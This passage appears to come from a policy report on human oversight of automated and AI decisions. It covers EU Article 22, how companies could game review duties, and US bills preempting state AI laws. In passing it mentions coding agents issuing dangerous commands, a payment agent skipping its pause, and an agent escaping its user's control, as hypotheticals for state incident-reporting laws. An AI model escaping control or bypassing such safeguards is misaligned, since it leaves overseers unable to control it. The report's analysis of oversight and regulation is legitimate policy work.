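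It is still unclear how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the rule to apply. Boardman and Lölfing describe the test as heavy reliance in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. A lender could have its staff overrule a few borderline scores to look independent. Regulators could detect this by checking how often applicants with low scores get loans.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that companies could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The change would have weakened the incentive to add a token reviewer, but only by making full automation easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticized the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then left the change out of a compromise draft in early 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital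 Omnibus*. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act was a separate law and didn't change Article 22.

### What reviewers catch

People miss many of a machine's errors even when they have real authority. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Anthropic's testers caught an even smaller share of a coding agent's dangerous commands. Neither result shows how much haste contributed to the misses.

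Patent offices provide better evidence of how time affects the quality of review. Research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) found that when examiners are promoted and given less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. Promotion may change more than an examiner's hours, but the pattern is consistent with rushed review.

Faster review can also be more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant doesn't respond. With an AI assistant, they were 6 percent more accurate and over 25 percent faster. A rule requiring a fixed number of minutes per case would have kept them from saving that time.

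Careful review can be very expensive when there are many decisions. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, according to its comment in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. Spending one minute on each application would occupy about three full-time employees for a year, and spending ten minutes would occupy about 31.

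### 400 decisions in 400 minutes

In an invented example, software makes 400 decisions a day, 20 of them wrong, and the company employs one reviewer who has 400 minutes a day to check them. A glance takes one minute and catches 5 percent of errors, while a proper check takes ten minutes and catches 80 percent.

| What the reviewer does | Decisions reviewed | Errors caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
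| Glances at every decision | 400 | 1 |
| Properly checks a random 40 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Properly checks the riskiest 40, which contain half the errors | 40 | 8 |

If the law requires a person to review every decision and inspectors count signatures, only the first approach complies, and it catches the fewest errors. Properly checking all 400 decisions would catch 16 errors but take ten reviewers, and the inspector would give the company no extra credit for the other nine.

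The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in 1991. When someone has several tasks and only one is easy to measure, a stronger reward for that task draws effort away from the others. Signing is the easily measured task here, so a larger fine for each missing signature would make the reviewer even less willing to spend ten minutes thinking about a doubtful case.

The company may not see the damage in its own records, because it learns only of the errors that somebody detects. A reviewer who glances at everything reports one error in 400, which makes the software look 99.75 percent accurate when it is 95 percent accurate. Ten careful reviewers would report 16 errors, so the company with better oversight would seem to have worse software. A regulator that punished companies for the errors they reported would discourage them from looking for errors.

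### Five ways to write the duty

A law can measure more than signatures, but companies can game the alternatives too:

| Duty | What an inspector checks | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | How long each case stays open | Reviewers leave a case open while doing other work |
| Maximum workload | Cases per reviewer per day | It bundles several decisions into one case |
| Authority to overrule | Written powers and how often reviewers use them | It punishes delays, or has reviewers overrule trivial cases |
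| Planted errors | Share of the errors that reviewers catch | It plants obvious errors, or reviewers refuse everything doubtful |
| Outcome audits | A fresh examination of a sample of finished decisions | It picks an easy sample or a friendly auditor |

A workload limit is probably the best place to start, because inspectors can check it easily and it rules out the worst arrangements. A limit of 40 decisions a day would make the one-minute reviews in the example illegal, though it can't ensure that a reviewer concentrates for the ten minutes.

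Planting errors directly tests whether reviewers are paying attention, but only if enough errors are planted. If reviewers must catch at least 70 percent to pass, a reviewer who really catches half of all errors would pass 19 percent of the time with five planted errors and 6 percent with 20. The test also has to count the good decisions a reviewer refuses, because otherwise someone who refused everything would get a perfect score.

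Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In the study of AI-drafted messages, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. A test without omissions could therefore make an automatic reviewer look like a better substitute for a person than it is.

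Outcome audits come closest to measuring what the public cares about. An auditor can often establish that a lender used the wrong income, but will struggle to determine which of two applicants would have been the better nurse. Audits under Local Law 144 also measure outcomes, though only differences between groups, and they show the risk of letting the company hire the auditor and control publication. A regulator should choose both the auditor and the sample.

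Oversight duties are harder to game when they are combined. Reviewers who reject everything to pass a test with planted errors would do badly in an outcome audit. A company that bundled decisions to meet a workload limit would leave its reviewers less time to catch the planted errors.

### Responsibility without review

Defenders of nominal review can reply that a signature still establishes who is responsible. The company can't blame the software, the applicant knows whom to complain to, and a reviewer who must sign may at least stop the worst decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* similarly assumes that reviewers or the organizations using the AI remain accountable for the errors that are discovered.

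This is a good reason to put a name on every decision, but it doesn't have to be the reviewer's. The reviewer who glances at 400 decisions would be answerable for 19 errors they had no time to find. The company might also use the reviewer as a scapegoat. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator of Uber's car but not Uber. A law could instead hold the company liable and require it to name the manager who sets the reviewers' workload, since that manager can hire more reviewers or automate fewer decisions.

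## US bills that would override state AI laws

States can require human oversight of AI agents only if Congress leaves them the power to do so. Since 2025, members of Congress, the White House and Anthropic have all proposed federal laws that would displace some state AI laws. None had become law by early December 2026. The proposals differ in how much freedom they would leave states to require such oversight.

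### How a national minimum becomes a maximum

A federal minimum standard for AI also becomes a maximum if Congress bars states from setting stricter ones. Suppose Congress requires AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. If states may require faster reporting, New York can keep its 72-hour deadline. If Congress bars states from regulating incident reports, New York loses that deadline and no state can require reports sooner than 15 days, even though the federal reporting requirement is worded the same.

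Federal law can treat state law in three ways:

- **A floor that leaves stricter state law standing.** The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, a bill so far published only in outline, promise this. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".
- **A federal rule that displaces state law on the same subject.** The FRONTIER Act would set national rules for audits of frontier developers' safety measures and stop states from adding their own.
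- **A bar on state law with no federal rule in its place.** The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have done this.

### From a bare ban to a national rule

The moratorium, part of a budget bill, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, except laws that make AI easier to adopt. Its supporters offered to cut the ten years to five, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The vote is weak evidence about how later bills will fare, because those bills would impose federal duties in place of the state laws they override.

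President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the administration to draft a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws, which the order could not repeal by itself. EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025) notes that the recommended bill was to exempt child safety laws. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a White House framework for Congress that would let states keep general laws against fraud, control zoning for AI infrastructure and decide how their own agencies use AI. States could not regulate AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

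That argument applies better to rules about training models than to rules about using agents. Developers sell the same model in every state, so a California rule about training affects Texans who had no vote on it. But whether a Denver insurer has a person check a rejected claim mostly affects the insurer and its Colorado customers.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and have a federally licensed organization check them twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development"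 of an AI model, but they could still enforce laws on deployment and use.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and lists other laws as preempted. Roll Call notes that the draft makes no such distinction. The practical effect depends on whether a federal duty replaces the state one. A California law requires model developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and the draft would end that duty for small developers without replacing it. Voluntary standards would replace part of another California law, on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. For these duties, the draft is closer to the 2025 moratorium.

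A federal law can also be looser than the state laws it overrides. The draft would allow 15 days to report most incidents, longer than New York and Illinois allow, and it has no equivalent of the disclosure statements both states require. But it would require audits twice as often as Illinois does, and auditors would need a license.

The sponsors reworked the frontier AI provisions over seven weeks and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains its three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below:

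| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Retain a licensed organization to assess whether safety measures are adequate |

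The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable on new evidence.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) narrows the override to three subjects: developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they handle that risk, and incident reporting. But it drops the three-year limit, so states would lose their power over these subjects indefinitely.

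The bill is also unclear about whether it overrides existing state laws. It bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could keep enforcing SB 53 if "new" means later than the Act, but probably not if it means additional to the federal duties. The sponsors' summary supports the second reading, because it names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

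In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published its text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which laws it would override or for how long.

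On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

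| Proposal | Main duty | State law displaced | When the override ends | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | None | Most laws restricting AI | After 10 years, later 5 | Rejected in July 2025 |
| Executive order | None for companies | None by itself | Not applicable | Congress has not passed the law it seeks |
| Great American AI Act | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed audits | Laws specifically on model development | After 3 years | Discussion draft, partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
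| FRONTIER Act | Similar duties in three tiers, plus emergency orders | Developer duties on three subjects | No date | Introduced in the House, not law |
| Senate draft | Duty of care | State AI laws, extent unknown | Unknown | Not law; no text as of mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluations by unlicensed evaluators | Some state laws | Not reported | Not law; Anthropic promised new wording |
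| SAFE AI Act | Frameworks, incident reports, transparency | No stricter laws, according to its sponsors | Not applicable | Outline published on 19 November |

Congress has been slow to advance AI bills in general. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

### What would happen to a state law on supervising agents

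The Great American AI Act draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A state law on human oversight may regulate development, deployment or both.

DLA Piper, in *US Federal*, expects many state laws to survive, including those on companion chatbots. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, is less sure. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) predicts that courts would look at what a law does, whatever its wording. The precedent is a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect did so. By the same reasoning, a rule about using AI would be overridden if companies could realistically obey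 it only by training their models differently.

No court has interpreted either bill, so the following table gives only the most likely readings:

| Hypothetical state law | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer must have a person review each claim its agent rejects | Allowed | Allowed |
| A payment agent must be able to pause before each payment | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
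| An agent must reliably stop when a reviewer tells it to | Probably barred | Probably allowed |
| A developer must have people approve what agents do while training its next model | Barred | Probably allowed |
| A developer must tell the state when an agent escapes its user's control | Unclear | Barred |

The first law regulates deployers, which both bills leave to the states, although the 2025 moratorium would have blocked even this law. The second law doesn't regulate training, because a company can comply by adding a permission prompt to the software around the model, like those in coding agents. The third law is at risk under the June draft because making an agent stop reliably may require training.

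The fourth concerns supervision inside AI companies, where agents now do part of the research on their successors. Under the June draft, this work would count as development even though the company is also using an agent. The FRONTIER Act would probably not override a state law on this supervision, because the law would not require disclosure, audits or incident reports. A developer could still object that the Act expressly protects state rules on deployment only if they impose no duties on model development.

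The FRONTIER Act would block state incident-reporting rules without fully replacing them. It would require reports of critical incidents involving frontier models, but it would bar states from requiring reports of safety incidents involving any AI model, including the "material failure of a safety mitigation". If a small developer's payment agent skipped its pause, no federal rule would require a report, and a state couldn't require one from the developer. The state could require the company using the agent to report the incident, unless that company had also built the model, because the bill exempts only companies that are "solely" deployers.

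The June draft could override part of the oversight rule in Colorado's new law and leave the rest in force. Bullock lists the law among those the draft would almost certainly preempt. But the law's right to human review binds deployers, so a court might keep that right and strike down only the developer's duty to explain how to monitor the system. Colorado would then have a minimum standard for deployers only, and their reviewers would probably get less information from developers.

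### One national standard or fifty

Obernolte and Trahan argue that one standard would give developers clear rules and prevent a patchwork of state laws. Under the June draft, state attorneys general could still enforce the federal duties, so the federal government "isn't a single point of failure", according to Trahan's office. This addresses the worry that a federal regulator might do nothing about violations, but it doesn't help a state that considers the duties too weak.

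Many AI companies want preemption because they don't want to comply with a complicated set of state rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The more those rules overlap, the weaker this argument is. Suppose complying with one state's frontier law costs a developer $2 million a year. Complying with fifty unrelated laws would cost $100 million, a fifth of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. If each further state adds only 5 percent of the first state's cost, the total is $6.9 million. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are much closer to the second case because they share definitions.

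The cost argument is stronger when state laws conflict, for example if one state requires a developer to publish test results that another treats as confidential. It is weaker for rules about deployers such as insurers, which already follow different insurance laws in different states.

A national rule could also be stricter than the state laws it replaces. Under Illinois's law, developers choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects this to cause a race to the bottom, with auditors competing to give their clients the least trouble, because Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complex audit program. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards for their work and revoke licenses. Bullock also cites xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare, general framework. A federal regulator with the power to set minimum requirements could demand more.

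The FRONTIER Act would only partly fix the problems with audits. Developers in the top tier would need a licensed verifier, but those in the middle tier could hire any auditor with "demonstrated competence" and no financial stake in the company. Bullock considers almost the same wording in Illinois's law too vague, and the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from improving on that wording for the audits the Act covers. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, so people harmed by a careless verifier would have little recourse against it. The verifier could, however, lose its license if the model's safety measures proved inadequate.

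Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the June draft. He told Roll Call that it takes the current floor in state law and "turns it into a federal ceiling", and that states have acted on technology while Congress stalled. The draft's slower incident deadline supports his criticism. But its licensed audits and rulemaking powers go beyond anything in the three state laws, so his criticism is stronger when applied to laws that states haven't written yet.

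It is uncertain how much those future laws would have added. CSIS found that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that reflected what companies already did became law. If that continues, preemption would prevent little. Bullock expects states to pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. Trahan's change of mind makes this plausible. Trahan had long wanted more AI oversight, but agreed to a bill with preemption only after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026.

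Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption. He proposed that Congress override state laws on transparency, audits and incidents only in exchange for federal duties on the same subjects. He also argued that if Congress passes no law, officials will keep improvising, as the administration did in June. It used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice took the model away from everyone.

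The FRONTIER Act came much closer to a one-to-one exchange, apart from its broad bar on incident reporting. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, though he still saw flaws. The campaign group Public Knowledge also backed it.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Its October draft would have overridden some state laws, but Amodei's November essay favored a federal floor in most areas. The two are compatible if the override is narrow, and the rewritten clause will show whether it is. If Anthropic accepts a floor, it has no reason to leave out a savings clause that preserves stricter state laws.

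### Keeping a minimum from freezing

A savings clause is the simplest protection for state laws. The one in the Fair Labor Standards Act let states raise their minimum wages while the federal rate stayed the same. A savings clause in an AI law should explicitly mention duties on developers, because a clause that saves only laws on "use" would leave courts to decide what counts as development.

If states can exceed a federal minimum, companies lose the single rule they want. Congress could still limit the number of rules, as the Clean Air Act does for cars. Trahan's office cites that Act as a model for the June draft, but the draft resembled it only in sharing enforcement. It gave no state California's power to go further. An AI law could let one state set a stricter standard for frontier developers and let other states copy it. That state would have great influence over the whole industry,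 and the arrangement might not last if Congress could withdraw its permission, as it did with California's waivers.

An expiry date shifts the burden of winning a vote in Congress from states that want to end an override to companies that want to keep it. If a three-year override took effect in January 2027, states could regulate again in January 2030 unless Congress voted to extend it. Trahan's office defended the three-year limit as a way of forcing Congress to stay involved. The FRONTIER Act's override has no expiry date, which makes Bullock's fear of freezing a 2026 framework more realistic, although the override covers fewer subjects.

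Letting an override of state laws expire can also leave a gap in oversight if federal powers end at the same time. According to Roll Call, the June draft would have ended the powers of its lead agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after the same three years. States would have regained their authority just as the federal program lost its regulator, and a state that had dismissed its own staff would have needed time to replace them.

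The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce update parts of the law without a new act of Congress. The official would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year and could tighten them. The official would also review the thresholds for coverage every two years, but could only raise them. Raising them makes sense if powerful models become common and many turn out to be harmless. But better training methods may also produce dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, and the official couldn't extend the law to them.

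Revision also depends on someone doing the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's office in a single line among its definitions, yet gives it 180 days to write the main regulations. The bill sets no later start date for its bar on state laws, so the bar would presumably apply from the day the Act was signed. Large developers, however, would have at least a year to publish their frameworks, so states could lose their power to require such documents well before the federal duty began.

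Congress could close that gap by delaying the override on each subject until the federal rule on it takes effect. It could also suspend the override whenever the regulator misses a scheduled review. Companies that wanted one national standard would then have a reason to press for a well-staffed regulator.
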